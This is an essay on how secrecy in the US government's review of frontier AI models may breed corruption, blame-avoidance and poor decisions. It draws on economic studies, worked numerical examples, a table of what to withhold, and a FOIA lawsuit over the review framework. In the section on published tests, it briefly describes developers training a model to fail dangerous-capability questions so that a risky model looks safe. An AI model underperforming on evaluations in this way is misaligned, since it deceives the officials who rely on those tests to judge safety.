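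Suppose such an official has $1 million to spend and can secretly take 10% from the supplier. His ministry needs laptops, but anyone can look up the price of a laptop, so an inflated bill would stand out. He instead orders a custom database, which has no market price and is worth only $400,000 to the ministry. He receives $100,000 and the public loses $600,000, six times as much. If the government had taxed people an extra $100,000 and given it to him, the ministry would still have got its laptops.

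Secrecy also limits who takes part. Each person who knows about an arrangement could reveal it, so Shleifer and Vishny expected corrupt officials to keep the circle small and resist newcomers. If each person has a 2% chance of revealing the secret, independently of the others, it has about a 10% chance of getting out in a group of five and about an 80% chance in a group of 80. The official therefore has a reason to exclude the other 75 people, even if one of them is an engineer who would have seen that the plan doesn't work.

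Shleifer and Vishny also found that corruption is especially high where a weak government doesn't control its own agencies. When a company needs permission from several offices and each sets its own price, no office considers how much its price reduces what the others collect. Suppose 12 companies would apply if permission were free, and one drops out for every $1,000 added to the total price. A single office collects the most by charging $6,000, which six companies pay, for a total of $36,000. Two independent offices would each settle on $4,000. The total price would then be $8,000, so only four companies would apply, and the two offices together would collect $32,000, less than the single office.

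Officials in this example could ask for staff time, early access to a model or a change to its safeguards instead of a bribe. Officials from several offices reportedly take part in the US review of frontier models, so their separate requests could add up in the same way even if every official is honest. When the requests are private, officials in one office may not know what a company has already conceded to another.

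### A published test and a private access list

The following formula describes an official who cares about the public but also has something to gain:

payoff = wV + max(0, r − qF)

V is a policy's value to the public, and w is the weight the official gives that value. The private gain is r, the chance that somebody exposes it is q, and the penalty for exposure is F. The second part of the formula can't fall below zero, because an official who expects the penalty to outweigh the gain can turn the gain down.

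Suppose, using invented numbers, that w is 0.1 and F is 50. The official can either publish a test that determines which models are safe to release or keep a private list of organisations that may use a restricted model.

| Policy | V | r | q | wV | Private gain after the expected penalty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | 100 | 5 | 0.8 | 10 | 0, because 5 − 40 is negative | 10 |
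| Private list | 70 | 30 | 0.1 | 7 | 30 − 5 = 25 | 32 |
| The same list, with exposure likely | 70 | 30 | 0.8 | 7 | 0, because 30 − 40 is negative | 7 |

The private list gives the official a payoff of 32, against 10 for the published test, so the official chooses the list although it is worth 30 points less to the public. If the chance of exposure rises to 0.8, with the official's character and the penalty unchanged, the payoff from the list drops to 7 and the official chooses the published test.

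With these numbers, the official switches to the test once the chance of exposure passes 54%. A tougher penalty could have the same effect, but it would have to rise from 50 to more than 270, because the official expects to face it only one time in ten. Choosing more public-spirited officials would also work, if they gave the public's interest more than eight times as much weight.

An official with nothing to gain from the list would choose the test even if nobody were watching, by 10 to 7. If the list were the better policy, with a public value of, say, 110 because it kept a dangerous model away from criminals, an official facing likely exposure would still choose it, by 11 to 10. In this example, then, a greater chance of exposure changes only the bad choice. But the formula assumes that exposure doesn't change V. If publishing the list helped attackers choose targets, the policy would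 become less valuable. In some other models, secrecy improves decisions.

### Avoided blame as a private gain

The private gain in the formula need not be money. Stiglitz (1999) was chief economist of the World Bank and a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers when he wrote *On Liberty, the Right to Know, and Public Discourse*. He gave several reasons why officials who never take a bribe might prefer secrecy, including protection from blame. If a policy fails, officials can always claim that things would have been worse without it, and outsiders who lack the evidence can't easily show otherwise.

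If an official publishes a test with a pass mark and criminals later carry out an attack using a model that passed, everyone can see that the pass mark was too low and find out who set it. If the same official had approved users one at a time for unstated reasons, nobody could say which judgement was wrong. Avoiding that blame could easily be worth 30 points to an official whose career depends on it.

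The formula needs a small change to describe blame. An official may keep a bribe after exposure, but exposure ends any protection from blame, so the official gets r only if the secret holds. The private list's payoff is then 7 for its public value, plus 27 for the blame the official can expect to avoid, minus 5 for the expected penalty. The total is 29, still well above the payoff from the published test.

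Stiglitz described how this kind of secrecy sustains itself. Voters learn so little about what officials did that they judge them by results, and so give them credit or blame for luck. Because officials disclose so few failures, any failure that comes out is big news, which gives other officials a stronger reason to hide theirs. If disclosure were normal, one more admitted failure would matter less and hiding it would look worse, but no official wants to be the first to disclose.

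This could help explain why an agency that reviews frontier models would hesitate to publish its mistakes. If it announced that it had cleared a model with a serious flaw, it might look less competent than agencies that had announced nothing. UK AISI has partly avoided this problem because it has reported on so many models that another unflattering result is fairly routine. But those results mostly show the companies' weaknesses, and reporting its own errors would be harder.

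Stiglitz also argued that secrets give officials something to trade. An official who controls scarce information can pass it to reporters who treat him well and cut off those who don't. Much of what the public knows about the US review framework comes from leaks. Some leaked details were unflattering to the White House, so officials probably didn't control all the leaks. But the leakers chose which parts to describe, and nobody could check their accounts against the framework's text.

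Secrecy can also protect officials from political rivals. In Stiglitz's account, challengers who know less than incumbents make proposals that fit the situation badly, and voters become more nervous about replacing the incumbents. Members of Congress who want their own system for reviewing frontier models have a similar problem. If they draft a bill without having read the framework, they may repeat its mistakes or discard something that works, and the White House can then point out the flaws.

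Secrecy can make decisions worse even if nobody is seeking an advantage. To protect a secret, officials consult fewer people, so they miss useful advice and make more mistakes. The mistakes make them more defensive, and they consult even fewer people. For example, most discussions of the framework left out open-source developers, who might have pointed out that companies working with open weights wouldn't know whether they could submit a model.

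Stiglitz made these arguments in a lecture, drawing on economic theory and his own time in government. He didn't measure how often officials hide things to avoid blame, and he accepted that some secrets are legitimate, such as military plans in wartime. His argument is useful here mainly because it applies even if no one is corrupt.

### Favours that officials grant in public

An official can also grant a favour openly and hide only the reason for it. Coate and Morris (1995), in *On The Form Of Transfers To Special Interests*, studied this possibility to settle a disagreement between two schools of economists. The Chicago school argued that competition for votes pushes politicians to help special interests as cheaply as possible. The Virginia school argued that politicians can use more wasteful methods that are easier to disguise, because voters are badly informed.

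In Coate and Morris's model, voters are rational but don't know whether a policy is needed or whether a politician is "good" or "bad". Good politicians want whatever is best for society, while bad ones want to help a special interest, either by paying it directly or by approving a project that benefits it. Voters can see which option the politician chose. A direct payment looks like a favour, but even a good politician would sometimes approve the project, so approving it is weaker evidence that a politician is bad. A bad politician may therefore choose an unneeded project over a cheaper payment to protect his reputation.

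Suppose an official wants to give Company A $10 million. A subsidy would cost everyone else $10 million, and people would ask what it was for. Instead, the official delays a rival's model for a month and cites security. Company A gains $10 million in extra sales, while the rival and its customers lose $30 million. If the rival's model were dangerous, the delay would prevent $80 million of damage. Voters think there is an even chance of this, so they expect a benefit of $40 million. That exceeds the $30 million loss, so they approve of the delay and the official looks careful to them. But he has seen the test results and knows the model is safe, so the delay prevents no damage and costs everyone else three times as much as the subsidy would have.

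The trick works only if voters lack both kinds of information. If they had seen the test results, they would have known the delay was pointless. If they had already known that the official wanted to help Company A, he would have had no reputation to protect and might as well have paid the subsidy. Coate and Morris showed that politicians may choose the wasteful method when voters are uncertain about both, not that they always will.

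Requiring the government to announce its release decisions, as some proposals would, does little unless somebody independent can also see the evidence. The public learned of the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI almost immediately, but couldn't tell whether the danger justified them. Without the evidence, a restriction that protects the public can look exactly like one that protects a favoured company. Honest officials also have an interest in independent access, because without it they can't show that they are honest.

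### Effort follows what people can measure

Reviewing a model involves many tasks, some much easier to see than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how this affects someone who does several tasks for an employer, using the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Such teachers have a reason to spend more time on the basic skills the test covers and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the answers to improve her own performance rating.

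In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only imperfect measurements of what it produces, and pays a fixed amount plus a bonus that rises with those measurements. The worker dislikes risk and finds extra work costly, but will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. In the simplest case, the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best bonus for each unit of effort on the measured task is then:

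bonus = B₁ − kB₂

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The number k is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. (In the paper's notation, k is C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs.)

Suppose that reviewers of frontier models have to finish on time and also look for unusual dangers. Everyone can see whether they finish on time, but almost nobody can see how carefully they search. A unit of effort is worth 10 on speed and 15 on the search, and each extra unit spent on speed takes 0.8 units away from the search, a loss of 12. The best bonus for speed is therefore 10 − 12, or −2, because rewarding speed would lose more from careless searching than it gained from quick reviews.

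Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for cases where the unmeasured task is essential. In their example, a building contractor's courtesy and attention to detail are hard to measure, but the finishing date is easy to check. If the contractor can shift effort freely between these tasks, any bonus for finishing on time draws all effort away from the unmeasured ones, and in their model the job is worth nothing without them. The customer should therefore pay a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

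Government reviewers mostly receive fixed salaries, so the result applies to them only by analogy. But praise, promotion and a larger budget can work like a bonus, and secrecy affects which parts of the job can earn them. Outsiders know roughly how many evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026, but not how thorough they were. A company will complain about a late review straight away, whereas a missed danger may not come to light for months, if ever. Reviewers therefore have a reason to favor speed and volume over thoroughness, although no public evidence shows that CAISI's staff have done so.

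Under this theory, partial disclosure could also make a review worse while making it look more open. If an agency published only one score for each model, developers and reviewers would both concentrate on that score. If the test problems were public too, developers might even train their models on them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested that an employer give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, so that the person whose work is hard to judge isn't tempted by a reward for speed. In a review of AI models, one team could manage the timetable and deal with the company while another looked for dangers and had no deadline of its own. They also suggested restricting activities that compete for a worker's attention, which is most useful when the employer can't measure the main job well.

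Secrecy can also lead companies to shift effort from safety work to dealing with officials. Suppose a developer can afford either ten safety engineers or ten government-relations staff. If the government publishes its standard, the engineers know what to fix and raise the chance of an on-time release by 30 percentage points, while the government-relations staff raise it by only 5. If the standard is secret, the engineers have to guess what officials care about and raise the chance by only 10 points, while the government-relations staff can try to find out and raise it by 20. The company then hires the government-relations staff and does less safety work, even though no one has offered or asked for a bribe.

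The effect would be weaker for a company with its own reasons to make its model safe, such as a fear of lawsuits, and stronger for one that was afraid to ask officials what they wanted, as some companies reportedly were in June. Dealing with officials can also improve safety, because a company's experts can help the testers find problems, as OpenAI's may have done with GPT-5.6.

### Evidence from public budgets and village roads

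If officials prefer spending that hides their gains, corrupt governments should spend money on different things from honest ones. Shleifer and Vishny suggested that corrupt governments would favour defence and large building projects over education and health. In *Corruption and the Composition of Government Expenditure* (1998), Paolo Mauro compared government budgets with corruption ratings across a range of countries and found that the more corrupt ones spent less on education. A likely reason is that teachers' salaries and textbooks have well-known prices, while a fighter jet or a dam has few close comparisons.

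Mauro's result fits the theory but can't establish that corruption reduces education budgets. Poverty or bad government might cause both the corruption and the smaller budgets. The ratings also measured how corrupt people thought a country was rather than how much its officials stole.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, avoided both problems with an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a gravel road with a government grant, typically worth about $8,800. After the grants were awarded but before building began, Olken told 283 randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely inspect their projects. The others kept their usual chance of an audit, about 4%. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so an official who had stolen could expect some embarrassment.

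To find out how much had gone missing, Olken estimated what each road had really cost and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and the research team asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some material always gets lost during building, so the engineers also built several test roads, where they knew nobody had stolen anything, and used them to adjust the figures.

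On average, about 24% of the money was missing. Promising that an audit would definitely happen reduced this by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant. The result answered a serious concern that auditors might take bribes too, so that more audits would only move the stolen money from one official to another. The savings were large enough to make the audits cost-effective, as Olken reported in an earlier version of the paper.

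But the audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their relatives. Olken took this as suggestive evidence that officials may turn to another kind of corruption when one becomes riskier. Hiring a relative leaves no gap in the accounts, and the relative may do the work. Almost 20% of the money was still missing in the audited villages, perhaps because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom proof of theft.

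The access-list example can produce the same shift. Suppose exposure of the private list has become likely, so its payoff has fallen to 7. The official could now publish the test but quietly let one company skip part of it. This waiver has a public value of 85, a private gain of 15 and a 0.1 chance of exposure. Its payoff is 8.5 plus 10, or 18.5, compared with 10 for using the test honestly. The public is better off than it was with the private list, but the hidden waiver removes part of the benefit of openness.

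Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials had to explain their spending. In others, it added an anonymous comment form. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and people in those villages were more likely to discuss corruption openly. But neither measure produced a statistically significant reduction in the total amount missing.

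The invitations did reduce missing wages. Workers had a strong reason to make sure they were paid, but no single villager gained much from counting truckloads of gravel. Materials made up about three-quarters of the spending. The comment forms helped in some cases, but only when schools distributed them. When the village government was involved, local leaders could steer the forms to their supporters.

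### How far this applies to frontier AI

The theory matches AI oversight most closely in the choice that officials face. They control something valuable, permission or informal approval to release a model, and few people can see how they use it. The access lists of June 2026 also resemble a custom purchase more than a standard one, because outsiders have no obvious benchmark for judging whether an organisation belonged on them. The theory predicts that an official who wanted to help a particular company would find this kind of decision more useful than a published test.

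Some features of those lists fit the theory less well. The list for Claude Mythos 5 covered more than 100 institutions, too many to call a small circle. Its existence became public the same day, and every organisation on it knew that it had received access, so an official who wanted to hide a corrupt favour would have taken a considerable risk. The reasons for choosing each organisation are easier to hide, since far fewer people would have known them.

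Officials may also have kept quiet for reasons other than private gain. They may have wanted to avoid exposing an unfixed flaw or a company's trade secrets, or they may not have settled on any rules yet. An honest official could have withheld the same document as a dishonest one, so its secrecy is weak evidence of dishonesty. The theory is more useful for designing a review system than for judging the people who run the present one.

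Olken's experiment also gives only indirect evidence about secrecy. Officials in every village, audited or not, had to explain their spending at public meetings. The experiment changed the chance that a trained inspector would check their claims, and the inspector's visit made a much larger difference than better attendance at the meetings. For AI, this favours giving an independent body with technical staff full access to the test results, even if some remain classified. Publishing the framework would let many more people read the rules, but they couldn't tell from the rules alone whether officials had followed them.

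The study's finding that villagers monitored their own wages may apply here better than its other findings. A developer that missed out on early approval, or a hospital left off an access list, has a strong reason to check whether officials treated it fairly, and could do so if the criteria were public. But no company or customer gains much from checking whether the government looked hard enough for dangers that would affect everybody. Rivals might therefore catch favouritism fairly well without anyone checking the quality of the tests.

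Olken's measurements would also be difficult to repeat for AI releases. His engineers could dig up a road and work out what it should have cost. Nobody can measure so directly what a release decision should have been, because the harm that a restriction prevented never happens. Evaluators can retest a model, but they can't judge the decision by its outcome alone, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

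Investigators could still test some of the theory's predictions if they had the records. They could compare the organisations that received early access with similar ones that asked and didn't get it, and check whether lobbying or political donations predicted success better than security needs did. This would require the names of both successful and unsuccessful applicants, and the government has published neither. Investigators could also check whether officials relied more on informal requests once their formal orders began to attract attention, as the village officials turned to hiring relatives.

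## When secrecy serves oversight

A government that published everything about its reviews of frontier models would cause harm, because the files can describe working attacks, unreleased products and intelligence findings. Most of these reasons for secrecy justify withholding only particular details for a limited time, but officials can also use them as an excuse to hide other things.

### Attack details and time for repairs

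The full record of a cyber test includes the steps of each successful attack, and a criminal could try the same steps on a real company. Tests of biological knowledge carry a similar risk, since a good set of questions and answers could help someone make a weapon.

But only a small part of the material is dangerous, and the danger usually shrinks with time. Readers can learn how quickly a model broke into a test network without seeing the commands it used. Publicly describing a technique is much safer once the developer has blocked it, as with the Fable 5 jailbreak.

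Fixing a flaw doesn't always end the danger. Another company's model may have the same weakness, and no developer can update copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Some hospitals run old equipment that its maker no longer patches. For flaws like these, any fixed publication date might be too early. Officials could still say how serious the flaw was and what kind of system it affected, without explaining how to exploit it.

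### Developers that train for a known test

Suppose a government test contains 50 break-in problems and a model solves 20 of them. If the developer gets the problems, it can train the model to fail them, and the score might fall to 2. Officials would then think a dangerous model was safe, even though it would still solve 20 out of 50 new problems of the same kind.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examined when disclosure really allows this kind of gaming. The two law professors wrote about systems that judge people, such as loan applicants, but their reasoning also works for tests that judge models. They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk only if four conditions hold together:

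- The test is a loose enough stand-in for what officials care about.
- The disclosed information concerns something the applicant can change.
- The change is worth its cost to the applicant.
- The change improves the applicant's result without making the applicant more deserving.

Test questions can meet all four conditions, but most other parts of a review fail at least one. For example, a developer that starts keeping proper access logs because it learns officials will check them has done what the officials wanted. A developer also can't do anything about a rule that gives the NSA's director the final decision, even if it knows about the rule.

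Accurate tests are usually hard to game. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. Few people would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get the job, but many might volunteer ten hours in total. Some accurate tests, though, work only while the people being tested don't know about them. Police can identify a gang's members by watching its hideout, until the gang finds out and moves. Similarly, test questions measure a model's ability well only while its developer hasn't seen them.

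Schools publish the syllabus but not the next exam. A government could likewise publish the skills it tests, its scoring method and some old problems. But while the current problems are private, outsiders can't spot faulty ones and a developer can't easily challenge an unfair result. An independent technical body with access to the problems could do some of that checking.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that claims about gaming should be "rebuttable rather than dispositive", so officials would have to defend them against evidence. They would also require decision-makers to publish how often they wrongly approve or reject someone, and to show more sensitive material only to regulators. Error rates for frontier models would be rough, because officials review few models and never learn what a blocked one would have done. But officials could at least list the models they cleared that later turned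 out to have serious flaws.

### Company secrets and intelligence methods

CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers' cooperation, so if they leaked one company's secrets, they could lose access to its next model. Disclosure could also discourage research. If a published report explained how a developer trained its model, rivals could copy the method without paying to develop it.

The argument for trade secrecy applies to what a company made, but not to the government's own rules. Cofone and Strandburg accept trade secrecy only where disclosure would stop a company from recovering its investment. That reason doesn't cover a test officials design themselves, because the public has already paid for it. Officials can often show even a company's own secrets to an auditor or expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement, though the auditor may have interests of their own, especially if the company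 pays the fee.

Intelligence methods can need protection for much longer. If officials announce that a foreign group has obtained a model, the group may work out which of its computers the NSA is watching. The agency could then lose its source and any future warnings from it. Joseph and Poznansky explain in *Secret Innovation* (2024) that intelligence agencies also keep secrets from many of their own staff, because a foreign agent or a leaker can reveal only what they have seen.

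Secrecy can also extend to things that need it less. Joseph and Poznansky quote a senior official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The official wrote in 2001 that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s. Government officials can often publish a conclusion, such as that a foreign group gained access to a model, without revealing how they know.

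### Secrecy for risky experiments

Joseph and Poznansky also argue that secrecy can help an agency invent things. In their model, managers in open agencies reject some promising ideas at the start because they don't want to be blamed for the first experiments. A researcher who can work in secret may run a pilot anyway and ask for approval only if it succeeds.

Suppose a project has a 30% chance of passing its pilot (all numbers here are invented). If it passes, launching it would benefit the agency by 10 units. The political harm, such as the risk of a scandal or accusations of waste, is 2 units for the pilot and 5 for the launch. Whoever approves a step bears all of its harm, and the other person bears a fifth as much.

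A manager who approved the pilot would also have to approve the launch, so the manager expects 0.3 × (10 − 5) − 2, or −0.5, and refuses. A researcher who runs the pilot secretly bears only a fifth of the launch cost, expects 0.3 × (10 − 1) − 2, or 0.7, and goes ahead. The manager then expects 0.3 × (10 − 5) − 0.4, or 1.1, and is better off not knowing about the pilot. This can happen even if the two want exactly the same thing for the agency. The manager may also choose not to check on the researcher even when checking is free, because knowing would mean having to stop the work or take responsibility for it.

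Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the theory with two Cold War cases. The first is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, set aside $300,000 for it without the usual financial controls. Sidney Gottlieb's research team gave LSD to people without their knowledge or consent. Frank Olson, an Army employee, reportedly jumped to his death within weeks of unknowingly taking the drug. Dulles criticised Gottlieb's judgement, but investigators did not widen their inquiry to the whole programme. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful.

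The second is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. It began as an Air Force project, but the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, barred the team from building even a mock-up without his approval. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and he was under pressure to cut spending. The project's supporters then planned to cancel it publicly and restart it secretly at the CIA. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed American officials' minds about satellites, so Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after it as effectively a separate case. Their evidence that an open organisation turned the idea down is therefore stronger than their evidence that secrecy saved it.

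The theory supports letting a small team at CAISI try an unusual test without having to defend every failure in public. It gives much less support to secrecy once officials use that test to decide whether a company can release a model. In Joseph and Poznansky's account, secrecy works partly because managers avoid finding out what their staff are doing. MKULTRA shows how dangerous that can be, and the people responsible for a model review need to know what their evaluators have done.

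### Frank advice and experts who conform

Officials may also give better advice in private. Coglianese (2009), who had led a task force on making the US government more open, warned that "fishbowl-style transparency" could discourage internal debate and self-criticism. Staff might not ask an embarrassing but necessary question if they expected to see it on the internet. In a model review, a junior evaluator might say in a private meeting that the director's preferred test was useless, but leave that criticism out of a public memo.

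Secrecy can also protect people who expose wrongdoing. *Transparency vs. Good Government* (Aftergood, 2019) gives the example of a CIA whistleblower whose legally protected identity President Trump and his allies were demanding.

Candour is needed mainly in discussions before a decision. Staff can argue privately, then publish a rule and the reasons for it. Some parliamentary democracies seal cabinet papers for decades, but people can still read the laws that cabinets propose. Coglianese wasn't arguing for general secrecy, since the task force had made more than 25 recommendations for greater openness.

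Prat (2005) made this argument more precise using economic theory. *The wrong kind of transparency* distinguished between seeing what an expert did and seeing how it turned out. Experts who know others can see what they do may do what people expect a clever expert to do, even when the evidence points the other way.

Prat's working paper of the same title (2002) has a numerical example that also works for model reviews. In that setting, half of all models contain a new kind of danger, and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer always notices the danger when it is present. In every other case, a reviewer's evidence is no better than a coin toss. Each reviewer recommends restricting or clearing a model and wants only to look able.

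Able reviewers examine 20 dangerous models and 20 ordinary ones, and weaker reviewers do the same, for a total of 80 reviews. If they all follow their evidence, the able reviewers are right about all 20 dangerous models and 10 of the ordinary ones, while the weaker reviewers are right about 10 of each. Together they get 50 of the 80 right.

Now suppose the public sees every recommendation and later learns which models were dangerous. If people assume that reviewers follow their evidence, they will work out these chances that a particular reviewer is able:

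| Recommendation | The model was dangerous | The model was ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict it | 67% | 50% |
| Clear it | 0% | 50% |

A reviewer who recommends restriction never looks worse than one who clears the model, and sometimes looks much better. Every reviewer therefore has a reason to recommend restriction, whatever the evidence. If they all do, they are right in only 40 of 80 cases, and the public can't tell which reviewers are competent.

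If the public learns only whether each reviewer was right, reviewers do best by following their evidence. Able reviewers then make 30 of the 50 correct recommendations but only 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so a correct recommendation makes a reviewer look able.

This result depends on one recommendation looking much cleverer than the other. Prat also assumed that experts don't care which option wins, so the model leaves out officials who want to help a particular company. The public can usually see whether an AI model has been released, which makes it hard to reveal the outcome without revealing the decision. The argument is therefore a stronger case for keeping individual reviewers' recommendations secret than for hiding an agency's final decision or its test results. Prat found that revealing an expert's actions becomes safer as people learn more about the consequences. If governments published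 more about the harm that released models caused, they would have less reason to hide reviewers' recommendations.

Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that revealing consequences can also make decisions worse when some mistakes are much more harmful than others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Clearing a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm to the public, while restricting a safe one would do 5. The expected harm is 10 units for clearing the model and 4 for restricting it, so the public would prefer to restrict it. But a reviewer whose reputation depends on being right would clear it, because there is an 80% chance that it is safe. An agency that publishes reviewers' records should therefore report how serious their mistakes were as well as how many they made.

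### Rules that may not be settled yet

Semafor gave another explanation for the White House's silence in August 2026. It argued that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because the science of AI safety is so young. It compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to make safe. On this view, private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and the review mainly gives officials an early look at what is coming. That could help them plan cyberattacks and defences, and they would want to keep those plans private anyway. Semafor acknowledged, however, that governments don't use secret tests for medicines or cars, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the review.

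People who saw the framework said its definitions were vague, which fits this explanation. But officials can publish an unfinished method as a draft, as CAISI did in November with its guidance on measuring uplift. Semafor also pointed out that safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes, and outsiders can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. The military value of an early look justifies hiding how the NSA uses a model, but not how a company submits one. If companies already have to plan their launches around the framework, it is settled enough that their competitors need to see it too.

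### What to withhold, and for how long

The grounds for secrecy apply to some parts of a review much more than others.

| Item | Main reason for secrecy | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Redaction of the exact score |
| Test questions | Developers could train on them, and some could help attackers | Delay until officials retire them; permanent secrecy for weapon instructions |
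| Results | They may reveal unfixed flaws or unreleased products | Delay, then redaction of attack details |
| Procedure | A few details could expose secure facilities | No general secrecy; minor redactions |
| Criteria for access | Impostors could learn how officials check applicants | No secrecy for the criteria; redaction of the checks |
| Names of partners | Attackers could target them, and customer lists are confidential | Delay, with exceptions for a few sensitive partners |
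| Legal authority | None of these grounds applies | No secrecy |

Publishing an exact threshold would show developers how much of a model's ability they had to hide, and show foreign governments what worries American officials. A general description would reveal much less. If officials said they wanted to see any model that could break into a defended company network without human help, most developers would still know whether to contact them.

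Test questions need to stay private while officials are using them. Officials can publish most of them later, but instructions for making a biological weapon remain dangerous.

Officials can withhold results until the developer has released the model and had a reasonable time to fix its flaws. Prat describes a US proposal to make investment funds disclose their holdings more often. It allowed a delay, usually 60 days, so that rivals couldn't profit by copying the funds' trades. A similar delay could work for many model reviews, with extensions for flaws that take longer to fix. Officials could then publish the scores, the methods and the uncertainty in the results, as CAISI and UK AISI did for Kimi K3. They could leave out attack instructions and intelligence sources.

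The procedure covers how a company applies, who reviews its model, how long the review takes and how the company can appeal. Knowing this doesn't help a company make a dangerous model look safe. Officials wrote the procedure, so it isn't a company's trade secret. ONCD has claimed legal exemptions for the whole framework, but any sensitive material would justify removing only the passages that contain it.

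Published criteria for access could make applicants safer. If officials require partners to install security updates within two weeks, a hospital that starts doing so to get access becomes a better partner. Officials would have a stronger reason to hide how they detect companies that secretly buy access for others than to hide these criteria.

The hardest question is whether to publish the names of partners. Attackers could use a public list to find organisations that had a model with fewer safeguards, then steal their passwords to get access to it. The list would also reveal the developer's customers to its rivals. But without the names, outsiders can't check whether officials favoured particular companies. Officials could immediately publish the number of partners in each industry, then release most of the names when the model became generally available or after a fixed period, such as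 a year. An independent inspector could see the full list from the start.

Naming the law behind a restriction doesn't help anyone attack a computer or cheat on a test. Government lawyers may need privacy to discuss weaknesses in their case, but the Commerce Department could have published its legal basis on 12 June without mentioning the jailbreak.

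## Public records law, courts and Congress as routes to disclosure

Outsiders who want the review framework need either a law that compels its release or a congressional committee that can demand it. Protect Democracy is suing for its release in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, case 26-3064 in the federal district court in Washington. Democrats will be much better placed to demand it through a committee when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

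### From request to lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, four days after the White House said the framework was complete, Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), BIS and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and its legal authority. It also asked for the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse.

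FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to answer an ordinary request. A requester whose main work is informing the public can ask for faster processing if the matter is urgent, and the agency has ten days to decide whether to grant it. Only ONCD addressed the substance of the requests, replying that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Its figures partly support this explanation. The *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, but the office received only 13 new requests that quarter and processed 110.

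Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, shortly before the 20 working days ran out, so the dispute was at first about speed. The group asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and, by 30 September, to produce the records and a Vaughn index of anything they withheld. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that a later victory would be worth less, because officials would already have applied the hidden rules to several new models. Its supporters included a California state senator who represents part of Silicon Valley (Becker, 2026, *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*). California's legislature was about to vote on its own AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

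In a joint status report on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, records used to tell AI companies the terms of GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked separately which developers were taking part or had been considered.

The same day, the AI critic Gary Marcus reported that the government had released 132 pages (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages came from OSTP, which had redacted nearly everything in them. They showed that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions, but little else.

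Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that she expected to agree a production schedule very soon. The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ONCD then refused on 30 October.

### The 30 withheld records

ONCD answered for all four agencies. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the index on its website, and Bot Mutiny summarised the entries.

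| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, including one Commerce Department letter | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials were still writing to companies about trusted partners ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, so the selection of early users continued after the June disputes were over. The Commerce Department letter may be the one Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 26 June, which listed approved institutions.

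ONCD identified the draft executive order as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. This is odd because the draft is nine days older than the order President Trump signed. The draft apparently includes a discussion of legal powers with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The agencies may have no finished document setting out their authority, or their search may have missed one. Protect Democracy says officials have identified no statute expressly authorising the framework, although a government needs much less authority to ask companies to volunteer than to compel them.

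The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Officials may never have given companies written terms, but Protect Democracy could ask the court whether the agencies searched properly, which is a separate question from whether the exemptions apply.

### The exemptions ONCD claimed

To rely on Exemption 1, ONCD must show that officials classified the framework properly. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court above the one hearing this case, explained that the information must meet the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification. An authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Judges usually defer to officials' predictions about national security if the officials explain them in reasonable detail.

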